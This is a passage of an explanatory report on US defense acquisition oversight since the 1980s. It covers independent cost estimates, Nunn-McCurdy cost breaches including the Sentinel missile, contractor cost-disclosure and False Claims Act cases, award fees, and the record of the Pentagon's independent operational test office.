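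Some of the improvement may well be real. The fall from 27 to 3 percent is large, and McNicol and colleagues, in 2005, considered programs far enough along to measure once they were at least three years into development. But without figures for programs of the same age, an official cannot tell how much of the improvement will last.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of outside estimates, since the Pentagon was already using them before 2009. At most, it measures the combined effect of the 2009 act and later policies, including the requirement that services fully fund their own estimates. A median can also hide a few very expensive failures, which accounted for much of the difference between good and bad periods in McNicol's work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), GAO found in 2023 that 14 of 35 selected major programs accounted for $50 billion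 in projected cost increases.

The 2023 report also cites a fall in the average number of overruns large enough to require notifying Congress, from 6.25 a year to 2.27. Six years earlier, CAPE had warned in its own annual report that counts from before and after 2006 were not comparable because Congress had changed the rules.

### Why the estimates converged

CAPE attributes the smaller gap between its estimates and the services' to better data and methods. The Department of Defense reported that the services had moved toward CAPE's approach of building forecasts from actual costs, and that contractors were supplying more data than in the 1990s. Analysts across the Pentagon could use the same database. The differences had also become less spread out, so the smaller median difference was not just due to high and low estimates canceling out.

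The gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' would shrink if the services had copied a more accurate method, which would improve their estimates, or if CAPE had become more willing to accept their assumptions. Shared data could also narrow the gap, even if neither side deferred to the other, because two teams using the same incomplete records can make the same mistake. CAPE's estimate for the new nuclear missile differed from the Air Force's largely because CAPE had looked at additional programs.

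Under Pentagon procedures, a service has to sign its official estimate and send it to CAPE before CAPE delivers its own, which makes it harder for the service to copy CAPE's final figure. But it also lets CAPE see the service's estimate first. When the two differ by more than 10 percent, the teams meet to work out why and look for better data. GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices* treats reconciling an estimate with an independent one as part of making it credible. However, the gap that remains does not show which team changed its estimate, or why.

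The 2005 study shows why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Even on its more generous count, three of the 17 estimates that both sides broadly accepted were wrong by more than 25 percent. Checking accuracy for newer programs would require comparing both original estimates with final costs, as McNicol and colleagues did for the older ones. CAPE's figures for the gap between the two estimates do not include that comparison.

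CAPE's staffing also gives some reason for caution. The office had planned to grow to 210 civilian staff after the 2009 act, but its authorized number peaked at 150 in fiscal 2011 and fell to 120 by 2020. These staff also did work unrelated to cost estimates. In 2018 RAND concluded that CAPE lacked the staff or data to do all the cost work the law required, or to do it rigorously. The 2023 report warned that cuts to the shared cost database had put the quality of estimates at risk. An overworked office has less time to develop its own estimates, though none of this shows that CAPE gave in to the services.

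### CAPE after 2023

The House voted in 2023 to abolish CAPE and repeal the legal requirement for independent estimates. The Biden administration opposed the plan and cited the fall in median cost growth from 27 to 3 percent. Congress kept the office but ordered the Pentagon to set up a separate team to challenge CAPE's methods, assumptions and data. By September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*.

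In written answers in late 2025, Payne, CAPE's acting director and the nominee for the permanent job, put the median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' at about 2 percent and supported an independent team to check CAPE's work. Payne described the cost staff as "stretched" but able to meet their legal duties by delegating some work to the services. Delegating may be a sensible use of scarce analysts, but it leaves more of the estimating to the services, whose claims CAPE is supposed to check. Payne also said that the Pentagon struggled to test important cost assumptions on the faster schedules of newer programs.

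Congress also expanded CAPE's role in the defense act for fiscal 2025, which requires CAPE's director to agree to certain lifecycle cost and schedule estimates sent to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Later evidence has not settled whether the improvement CAPE reported will last. In June 2026 GAO concluded that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs had wasted billions of dollars since 1990. This shows that serious cost problems persist, but the finding cannot be used to test CAPE's comparison because it covers years both before and after the 2009 act.

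The data behind future estimates may also change. Payne wanted to make cost reporting easier for contractors, especially companies new to defense work. Jamison (2026) reported in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* that Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg signed a memo in August 2026 ordering the development of software to automate access to contractors' financial systems. If CAPE's analysts can use that access, they could see actual costs sooner, and contractors could spend less time preparing reports.

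## 1982 to 2026: cost alarms, disclosure duties and penalties

Officials can use an independent estimate to correct a promise before they approve a program, but the estimate helps less once costs start to rise and the people reporting them would prefer to keep quiet. In 1982 Congress created an alarm for rising costs. Two older laws deal with contractors that withhold or falsify information.

### How the Nunn-McCurdy alarm works

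In the early 1980s, the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other prominent weapons ran well over budget. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy responded with a law that required the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major program's unit cost passed set limits. McCurdy expected bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a weapon was still worth buying, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Senator John Tower was less hopeful and compared the notices to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

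The law now has two levels of breach:

| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The original baseline is normally the one set when development is approved, and the current baseline is its latest revision. Until 2006 the limits applied only to the current baseline, so the Pentagon could avoid a breach by approving a higher one. When Congress extended the limits to the original baseline, the number of breaches jumped. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) lists 17 breaches in the program reports for 2005, 13 of them for growth over the original baseline.

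Program managers report unit costs every quarter to their service's acquisition chief, who decides whether a breach has occurred. If one has, the Pentagon has 45 days from the end of the quarter to notify Congress. The notice, which is all the law requires after a significant breach, explains the increase and names the people responsible for controlling costs.

A critical breach leads to a review of what caused the growth and what the alternatives would cost. Since 2009 the Pentagon has had to end the program unless it certifies that:

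- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job;
- CAPE considers the new cost estimate reasonable;
- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further growth.

A program that survives usually loses its most recent approval, and its managers have to restructure it and apply again. In 2016, 255 days could pass between the program manager's first well-founded suspicion and the certification.

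### What followed the breaches

GAO counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs between 1997 and 2009. The Pentagon refused to certify two of the 47 programs, a Navy missile-defense system and an Army reconnaissance helicopter. It also ended five others, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason. The alarm therefore contributed to ending between 4 and 15 percent of the programs that set it off.

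The Congressional Research Service's figures for 2007 to 2015 are similar, with three cancellations linked to 24 critical breaches. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, says that four of 37 programs were canceled. However, 37 is the number of breaches, including less serious ones, not the number of programs, and one of the four cancellations dates from 2001.

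POGO calls the law a "box-checking exercise" and wants Congress to approve any program that continues after a critical breach. A weapon can be worth buying at the higher price, so a low cancellation rate doesn't prove that the Pentagon decided wrongly. Repeated breaches are stronger evidence of a problem. Eighteen of GAO's 47 programs had more than one breach, and the SBIRS-High satellites had four. Some of these repeat breaches came from a single overrun that passed the lower limit and later the higher one.

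Breaches have become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year for the decade beginning in 2012, down from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009. CAPE reported a similar fall. Tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better estimates may all have contributed, and few analysts credit the alarm itself. The law also exempts programs on a newer, faster purchasing route. In July 2026 GAO reviewed 23 of the largest such programs, which will cost at least $49 billion.

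The alarm can go off when nothing has gone wrong, because the law's measure of unit cost, unlike McNicol's, does not adjust for quantity. When the Army cut its requirement for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264, the cost per shell rose by nearly 200 percent and caused a critical breach, although the program's total cost fell by 36 percent. Since 2012, a program in this position has been able to keep its earlier approval.

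Officials can also use a smaller order as an excuse for cost growth. The Pentagon attributed the DDG-1000 destroyer's cost breach to a cut from ten ships to three, and said poor performance was not to blame. Its own root-cause analysis found that the program also depended on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start.

The alarm misses some overruns and comes late for others. In 2009, GAO applied the same percentage limits to research and development costs alone and found 13 more programs that would have breached them. Nearly 40 percent of the breaches GAO counted came after the decision to start production, when a program has fewer ways to change course.

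### The Sentinel breach

Sentinel is the Minuteman III replacement whose cost CAPE and the Air Force had estimated so differently in 2016. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, and the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in January 2024. By then the program was projected to cost about $160 billion, more than twice the original estimate of $77.7 billion, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*.

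In July 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified a scaled-back version of the Sentinel missile program, allowing it to continue. The Department of Defense put its cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. Most of the growth came from the silos, the launch centers and the conversion of the old sites.

LaPlante gave the reasons in the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024). He said that in 2020 the Pentagon had known too little about the ground facilities to make a good estimate, and that their design had not been mature enough for approval. He did not accuse anyone of deception. The alarm went off anyway, because cost growth triggers it whatever the motive behind the original figure.

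The alarm also went off before the extra money was spent. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said that none of the projected cost growth had yet occurred. Engineers had found it by speeding up the design of the ground facilities. The Pentagon could therefore have chosen another missile plan without first paying the overrun.

A team led by CAPE examined four or five alternatives, including keeping Minuteman III in service and using mobile launchers. LaPlante said each one either cost too much or failed to meet military requirements. The Pentagon had set those requirements itself, so the review was unlikely to favor a cheaper system that did less.

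To meet one of the five conditions, LaPlante certified that Sentinel mattered more than the programs that would lose money to pay for it. But General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said that the service had not yet chosen those programs, because the extra costs fell outside its five-year plan. Sentinel might well have outranked any of them, but the condition was especially easy to meet because nobody had to compare Sentinel with specific programs.

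LaPlante also withdrew the 2020 approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. In 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos instead of reusing the old ones. By October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120 of them, as Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*.

GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) put the Sentinel missile's first flight in March 2028, about four years late. Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reported that by September the program was aiming for 2027. The missile should enter service in the early 2030s instead of 2029.

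The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) set a year-end target for a new development approval. New cost figures were still not ready as that decision approached, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The $140.9 billion estimate predates the plan for new silos, and LaPlante's decision canceled the old baseline. More than two years after the certification, Congress still had no new baseline for measuring further cost growth.

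### Certified cost data

Sole suppliers have reason to overstate their costs. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires them to hand over cost data, such as labor costs and recent invoices, and certify that the data are "accurate, complete, and current".

Suppose a sole supplier negotiating the price of a radar lists one component at $1,000, based on last year's invoice, when its purchasing office already has an offer of $700. The government can later reduce the contract price by the resulting overcharge, even if the mistake was honest. If the company knew the data were out of date, it also owes a penalty.

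Suppose the supplier estimates that assembly will take 500 hours, and it takes 300. The certificate covers the facts behind the estimate but not the supplier's judgment, so the government has a claim only if the supplier failed to disclose facts that pointed to a lower number, such as records of similar work.

The act is also designed to catch inflated prices, not program baselines that are optimistically low. A company that wins a competition with an unrealistically low bid generally does not have to certify cost data.

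Much of the evidence for the act comes from purchases it doesn't cover. Toh and Gledhill report that 95 percent of the military contracts held by TransDigm, a spare-parts supplier, fell below the act's dollar threshold between January 2017 and June 2019. The Pentagon's Inspector General found that the high threshold and other loopholes had let the company make $20.8 million in excess profit. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the Pentagon classed the engine as a commercial item, which exempted it from certification.

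These cases show that overcharging happens without certification, but not how much of it certification prevents. The money auditors recover would also be an incomplete measure, because a contractor that expects an audit may never submit the inflated figure. The sums are also small next to program overruns. TransDigm's excess profit was less than a thousandth of Sentinel's projected cost growth.

### The dispute over disclosure

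Congress has raised the threshold for certified data several times, from $100,000 in 1962 to $2 million by 2025. That year the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill both proposed raising it to $10 million. The Senate version would also have exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a category meant to attract companies from outside the usual defense industry, and treated everything they sold as commercial.

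Supporters argued that the duty slows purchases and requires companies to provide figures they cannot easily produce, such as the cost of training or software development. A software firm with many private customers might decide that defense work isn't worth the effort. If enough firms stay away, the Pentagon loses competition that could have kept prices down without any certificate.

Toh and Gledhill reply that companies already track these costs and can charge the government for complying. They blame some delays on contractors that refuse to supply data, and point out that most Pentagon contracts already fall outside the duty. They would lower the threshold to $750,000. They see little evidence that the rules cause delays or weaken competition, although contract records would show little about companies that never bid.

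An exemption is easiest to justify when a product has many private buyers, because officials can check its market price. It is harder to justify for custom military AI. Toh and Gledhill note that a few companies dominate the market for the most advanced models, and that the technology is too new to have much of a price history. Yet the Army's licenses for Maven, Palantir's AI system for analyzing battlefield data, already count as commercial.

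The Pentagon's August 2026 order to automate access to contractors' financial systems could let the government collect the same data with less paperwork. But access alone would not replace certification, because a company can open its accounts without vouching that they are complete.

### Suing over false claims

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. Under it, the government can sue anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or uses a false record to support one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A company found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

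Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered, which gives insiders a reason to report evidence that an outside auditor might never find.

False test records can go undetected for decades, as they did at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which cast steel parts for Navy submarines. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches over about 30 years. A laboratory employee discovered the fraud in 2017 after noticing altered test cards. Bradken paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the government's claims, and a court later sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison.

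Thomas suggested to investigators that some of the changes reflected a belief that the Navy's requirement to test at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit was "stupid". Thomas may have thought the steel was good enough, but the entries were false, and investigators could prove it by comparing them with the original results.

A forecast allows no such comparison when it is made. If it turns out wrong, a court needs evidence of what the forecaster believed or knew at the time. In *Hooper v. Lockheed Martin* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that a deliberately low bid could violate the False Claims Act, but a plaintiff still has to show that the company knew its figure was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Engineers who honestly expect a new factory process to halve costs are not lying, even if similar processes have often failed. Newer penalties for false statements about AI safety are hard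 to apply to predictions for the same reason.

### Paying for results

The Pentagon also tries to improve contractors' performance with bonuses. Officials decide how much of an award fee a contractor has earned, while an incentive fee usually follows a formula based on cost, delivery or performance.

In 2005 GAO estimated that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees on the contracts GAO studied, regardless of whether the results met expectations. The median contractor had received about 90 percent of the available fees. Officials often gave contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed. When nearly all contractors get most of the bonus, they have little reason to improve, and outsiders can't learn much from the fees about how the work went.

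A formula can have the same problem if its standard is too loose. The F-35 program paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery. In June 2026 GAO reported that the contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee, so earning money from the fee did not prove that the aircraft had arrived on time.

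## 1983 to 2016: independent testing in realistic conditions

A weapon can arrive on time and at the promised price and still fail in combat. In the early 1980s, critics in Congress argued that the military services were buying weapons without finding out whether ordinary troops could use them against a capable enemy. Two Army vehicles became the best-known examples.

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army ordered production guns in 1982, although the radar still had trouble picking out targets. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded from tests in 1985 that the gun was little better than the weapons it would replace. He canceled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

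Jim Burton, an Air Force colonel, insisted on testing what enemy fire would do to the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry. The results forced the Army to improve the vehicle's armor and fire protection, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*. POGO, which campaigns for independent testing, was answering Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, who had cited the Bradley as an example of the harm the test office could do. POGO replied that other offices had found the Bradley's problems, in some cases years before the test office existed.

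### What the 1983 law changed

In 1971 Packard told each service to set up an operational test agency outside the commands that developed and bought its weapons, according to the DOD Inspector General's *Operational Testing Performed on Weapons Systems* (1996). But each agency still reported to the head of its service, which usually wanted the weapon. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an amendment creating a test office on the Secretary of Defense's staff.

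The President appoints the office's director, and the Senate must confirm the appointment. The services still run the tests with their own troops, but a service cannot start operational testing of a major program until the director has approved the test plan in writing.

Before full production, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. An effective weapon does its job when typical users operate it, and a suitable one is safe, reliable and easy enough to maintain that they can keep using it.

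The director cannot stop production. The official in charge can approve the weapon despite an unfavorable report, but Congress will have the same report.

### The first six weapons

The office had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff for its first few years. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the office's early work on six weapons: a scout helicopter, the Aquila drone, the Tomahawk cruise missile, a destroyer's air-defense system, the Maverick air-to-ground missile and pods that help pilots navigate and find targets at night.

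GAO found serious weaknesses in all six tests. In four, the operators were not typical, usually because the service had picked unusually skilled or experienced "golden crews". Contractors often helped with maintenance, although they would not be there in the field. During one Aquila mission, a contractor's technician entered the crew area uninvited and gave advice. Some targets were hotter, slower or easier to see than the Pentagon expected in combat. For one test, somebody got the weather data by telephoning the target area.

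The services then overstated the results. In four of the six cases, a service's test agency reported that a weapon had met a requirement when it had not. One agency credited a weapon with "vast superiority" over its competitors, although the weapon had beaten them in only two of five mission types.

The test office was supposed to catch such claims, but it often repeated them. It gave five favorable overall judgments of weapons' performance, and GAO found that the evidence contradicted or failed to support four of them. GAO found no statement that underrated a weapon. Since the errors all favored the weapons, Congress would have been justified in discounting even the independent report.

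The office also had little visible effect on production decisions. In three cases it supported production, and the Army proposed ending Aquila before the office could give its view. The office judged the scout helicopter effective in only one of its three roles, and the Pentagon bought 179 instead of the 578 the Army wanted. But three other Pentagon offices had also criticized the helicopter, so GAO could not tell how much the test office had influenced the decision.

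In the sixth case, the office told the Air Force that tests of the targeting pod did not justify full production, but agreed to hold off reporting to Congress unless the Air Force bought more than 81 pods a year. The Air Force had planned to buy 81 in the first year of full production, so it kept its schedule and avoided an unfavorable report.

GAO may have missed some of the office's influence, much of which was informal. Several staff members refused to list their successes because they thought publicity would make the services less cooperative. GAO also chose its six weapons from ten candidates, and the four it left out included the Sergeant York and the Bradley. Without a comparable set of tests from before 1983, GAO could not determine whether the new office had improved anything.

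### Thirteen weapons in 1997

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was much more favorable. It examined 13 weapons and concluded that the office had made testing more thorough and realistic, often over the services' objections.

The Longbow was an upgraded Apache attack helicopter with a radar mounted above its rotor. The test office insisted that a company of older Apaches take part in the same gunnery trials and mock battles. It also required the Army to count targets killed and helicopters lost, and to judge the Longbow against a goal of 20 percent improvement.

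Testers credited the Longbow with 300 "instances of lethality", compared with 75 for the older Apache, and found it about eight times more survivable. The older Apaches fired on friendly forces 34 times, and the Longbow never did. If the Army had tested only the Longbow, it could have reported how many targets the helicopter hit, but nobody would have known whether the upgrade was responsible.

The office had stepped in to make sure that the mock enemy in the same trials had a particular air-defense weapon. The Army planned to buy some of the new helicopters without the radar, and the trials showed that these could not get into position without a significant risk of coming under fire. That raised the question of how many of each version to buy.

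The C-17 transport aircraft did worse. The Air Force needed C-17s flying in close formation to drop a brigade of paratroopers, but wanted to test this only after the production decision. The test office insisted on a trial with part of a brigade and its equipment.

Testers found that turbulence behind the aircraft could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse, which could kill the jumpers. The aircraft therefore had to fly five and a half minutes apart, so a brigade drop that the Army wanted to finish in about half an hour would take two and a half hours. The Pentagon approved full production anyway, but the Army did not approve mass drops from close formation, and the two services kept working on the problem.

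The Pentagon also approved full production of the M1A2 tank after the office found it unsuitable. The turret sometimes moved without a command and the machine gun could fire by accident. The Army considered more operational testing unnecessary, but the Secretary of Defense required it. Some of the same faults returned in 1995, and the Army made more changes. The faults did not recur in the next round of tests, which began in July 1996, so the office's report led to a safer tank even though it had not delayed the production decision.

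GAO chose weapons whose testing the office had affected, so the 13 cases can't be used to estimate how often the office made a difference. GAO also did not determine whether the extra tests were worth their cost. A year earlier, the Inspector General had found the planning of operational tests generally adequate. But the office's annual report gave Congress incomplete or inconsistent assessments of 16 of 65 weapons.

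### Why independence mattered

GAO called the test office's independence and its authority to report directly to Congress the foundation of its effectiveness. A program manager must consider cost and schedule as well as performance. Another test costs money and may reveal a problem that delays production. The test office considers only performance, and its staff do not work for the people building or buying the weapon.

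The services need the office's approval for their test plans, so they have to negotiate with it. The separate report to Congress also makes it harder for one senior officer to hide bad news, as an admiral had done with the A-12. Testers inside the services told GAO it was easier to take unpopular positions when the office backed them.

The office could also draw its own conclusions from a service's data. In 1996 the Air Force judged Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground by radar, "suitable with deficiencies". The test office called it unsuitable as tested, because it had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria and the rest needed more testing. When terrain blocked the radar's view, the Air Force recorded "nothing significant to report", and the office objected that the crew could not have seen anything.

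But the office was just as independent under the law in the 1980s, when it repeated inflated claims. Independence let it disagree with the services, but it also needed enough staff, good data and a willingness to use its powers. Between fiscal 1990 and 1997, its authorized staff fell from 48 to 41 while the number of programs it oversaw rose from 186 to 219. A deeper staff cut followed in 2025.

From 1995 the Pentagon added to the pressure on testers by putting them on joint teams with program managers, which were meant to settle disagreements early. One member of the test office described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people. The Inspector General recommended that the office's representatives not vote on these teams, to protect their independence.

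A later dispute shows what direct reporting could achieve and how long it could take. The Navy was developing an unmanned vehicle to tow a mine-hunting sonar, and the vehicle had to average 75 hours between serious failures. Michael Gilmore, the test office's director from 2009, describes the case in its annual report for 2016. After tests in 2013, the office put the average at 31.3 hours and found no statistical evidence of improvement. The Navy told Congress that year that reliability was "substantially exceeding requirements", and a published Pentagon report later repeated an estimate of 75.3 hours.

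The office kept sending its analysis to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, but development continued. In August 2015 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote to express concern. The Navy then commissioned an independent review and canceled the program in early 2016. Officials had received the less favorable estimate more than two years earlier, much as Betti had received the warning about the A-12.

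### Patriot and claims from combat

Combat is the most realistic test, but it rarely produces good data. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot missiles to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. After the war, the Army claimed success rates of more than 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel. By April 1992, it had lowered these figures to more than 70 percent and more than 40 percent.

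The definition of success had changed along with the numbers. An Army general told Congress that the President had used "intercepted" to mean that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky, so a Scud could count as intercepted and still deliver its warhead.

In September 1992 GAO reported that only about 9 percent of engagements had strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. Such evidence might be Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, or debris on the radar after the Patriot exploded.

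The Patriot may have succeeded in some of the other 91 percent of cases. In most cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell, and GAO concluded that no one could say with certainty how well the missile had performed. The Army's final figures might have been close to the truth, but the surviving records could not support them.

The Navy made a similar argument about a kit that lets tanker aircraft fire missiles at ground targets. Troops had used the kit in combat since 2010, so the Navy wanted only limited testing of an updated version. The test office examined the combat data and found that the missiles generally worked, but the data came mostly from attacks on stationary targets, in daylight and from one altitude. The Navy agreed to work with the office on tests that would fill the gaps.

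### Cutting government testers in the 1990s

Developmental testers should find most of a weapon's faults before operational testing begins. The Pentagon weakened developmental testing during the 1990s as it loosened its oversight, and Congress ordered cuts to the acquisition workforce four years in a row, starting in fiscal 1996.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, later examined the consequences. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) describes how differently the services had changed:

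| Service | Changes in developmental testing |
|---|---|
| Army | Government testing became optional. Between 1991 and 2007, military staff fell from 1,836 to 61 and civilian staff from 5,610 to 3,076, while contractor staff rose from 3,072 to 4,599. |
| Air Force | Prime contractors increasingly ran the tests. Contractors grew from about 20% of the test workforce in 1994 to about 50% in 2003. |
| Navy | Staff fell by 10%, but government testers kept their hands-on role. |

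Air Force testers wrote about 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s but only about 50 a year from the mid-1990s. In 1999 the Pentagon broke up the central office that oversaw developmental testing. Some contracts from the period did not give the government access to the contractor's test data.

About half of the programs that completed their initial operational tests after 2000 proved ineffective, unsuitable or both. The board called this a dramatic increase in failures and identified poor reliability as the main cause. Figures from the board and from the test office's reports for 2014 and 2016 give a rough picture of the results over time:

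| Period | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2007 | Programs completing initial operational tests | About 50% ineffective, unsuitable or both |
| Fiscal 1999–2007 | 264 Navy operational tests | 86% effective, 67% suitable |
| Survey centered on fiscal 2013 | Reliability in initial operational tests | 44% met their goal |
| Fiscal 2016 | Reliability of 26 systems in later-stage operational tests | 42% met their goal |

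These rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The board's charts of test results cannot show how much the failure rate rose, because they start in 1997 or later, after the cuts had begun.

The Navy kept its government testers, so it is a possible comparison group. Its figures imply that between 33 and 47 percent of its tests ended in at least one unfavorable finding, depending on how often the same system failed on both measures. That is somewhat better than the 50 percent for all programs. But the Navy figure counts tests instead of programs, and the overall figure includes the Navy, so this is weak evidence that keeping government testers helped.

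### Why more testing was not enough

The board set out to improve developmental testing but soon concluded that better testing "could not remedy poor program formulation", meaning bad planning by a program's managers.

In the 1980s, many defense programs used a practice called reliability growth. Engineers tested a system from early in development, found out why it broke, fixed the cause and tested it again. Programs using this approach increased the average time between failures about fourfold, according to Pentagon data from 1980 to 1988. Most programs dropped the practice in the mid-to-late 1990s. They relied instead on a test late in development, when changing the design was slow and expensive, to show whether the system met its reliability target.

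The board found that the officials who certified a weapon as ready for operational testing usually knew about its major shortcomings. They rarely postponed the test, because money was short, long-term upkeep had low priority and commanders wanted new equipment quickly. More testers would have helped little if officials were already ignoring the existing testers' findings.

The board also could not isolate the effect of the cuts, because weapons were becoming more complex and relied on more software, and many experienced engineers had retired. The board thought many of the bad decisions would probably have happened even without most of the decade's reforms. Extreme cost growth also returned in the late 1990s, which supports the view that oversight had become too weak, though the same changes in contracting affected both results. *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015),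 a Pentagon report, described cutting testing and other government functions too far as "a mistake we have made in the past".

Restoring the rules did not quickly reverse the decline. In 2011 the Pentagon required program managers to plan for reliability throughout development. In its *FY 2014 Annual Report*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported that 89 percent of surveyed programs had a reliability growth strategy, but it found no similar improvement in test results. Programs did better if they wrote reliability into the contract or required a system to reach a set standard before operational testing. These steps may not have caused the better results, since well-run programs may have been more likely to take them.

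### When the requirement is the problem

A weapon that misses its reliability target isn't always bad. The Air Force wanted a new long-range radar to run for 30 days, or 720 hours, without a critical failure. It turned this goal into a requirement for an average of 720 hours between such failures, which is much less demanding.

If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through a period of *t* hours without one is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of hours between failures. A system that averages 720 hours between failures therefore has about a 37 percent chance of running for 720 hours, or 30 days, without one. A 90 percent chance would require an average of more than 6,800 hours. After the test office pointed this out, the Air Force decided that it did not need 30 days without failure and lowered the requirement to 495 hours.

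A weapon can also meet its main requirements without doing its job. The Navy bought the P-8A aircraft partly to hunt submarines. Its key requirements covered reliability, self-protection, radios and the number of torpedoes and sonar buoys it could carry, but not whether it could find a submarine. The test office worked with the Navy's testers to measure how well it did this. In contrast, the Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key requirements, and the office still judged it effective because it performed at least as well as its predecessor in every type of mission.

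Averages can also hide failures. A Navy helicopter's system for aiming missiles at small boats appeared to meet its requirements on a simple average. When analysts separated the results by operating conditions, the system fell well short in some of them. A commander who had seen only the average would not have known when not to rely on the system.

### Whether testing causes delay

Program managers have long complained that the test office adds time and expense to their programs. In 1993 an advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail and limited the services' discretion. It also objected to limits on contractors' participation in tests. The following year the Pentagon proposed reducing the office's authority. GAO opposed the changes because they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did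 not adopt them.

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) provided better evidence two decades later. It covered the 454 programs that the test office oversaw in fiscal 2010 to 2014. GAO asked the services which programs had disputes with the office serious enough to affect cost or schedule, and they named 42, or about 9 percent. GAO examined a sample of these and found significant effects in only a few cases, according to POGO. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that many disputes ended in the office's favor or seemed likely to.

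The services had good reason to mention their worst disputes, so the count of 42 is unlikely to seriously understate the number of open conflicts. But it excludes any program whose manager accepted an unnecessary test without objecting.

One of the disputes concerned a new combat helmet. The Marine Corps objected to revised test procedures that delayed its plans for rapid production. Testers found that the shell could bend inward far enough to cause serious injury or death. The helmet later passed the new tests, which provided evidence that it would protect the wearer. The Marine Corps then preferred it to the old helmet and went ahead with full production.

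The test office made its own study of 115 programs that had run at least six months late and had a full-production decision after 2000. Most had more than one reason for the delay:

| Reason for delay | Programs affected |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found during testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 |
| Critical Nunn-McCurdy breach | 34 |
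| Problems conducting the tests | 26 |

Problems conducting the tests, such as faulty instruments or unavailable test ranges, were never the only reason for a delay. The office concluded that programs run late because managers have to fix the faults that testers find. In 17 of the 87 programs with performance problems, testers found the problems only during operational testing, when design changes take longest.

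The office was defending its own work and overstated part of the result. It wrote that performance problems found in testing significantly affected the length of delays. But in its own analysis, chance could plausibly explain the effect of problems found in operational testing, and even more easily the effect of those found in developmental testing. Manufacturing and software problems were much more clearly linked to longer delays. The study also counted only tests that went wrong, so it did not measure the time a normal test takes.

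That time appears to be modest. Gilmore said operational testing generally cost less than 1 percent of a program's total, and he gave two examples of program managers who had exaggerated the burden. One complained that testing had taken almost as long as developing the software. The program had run for nine years, and its three operational tests had taken five months in all. Another said a test would add three months and $9 million, but the service's test agency estimated about 30 days and $300,000.

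## 1999 to 2009: maturity scores and set allowances for optimism

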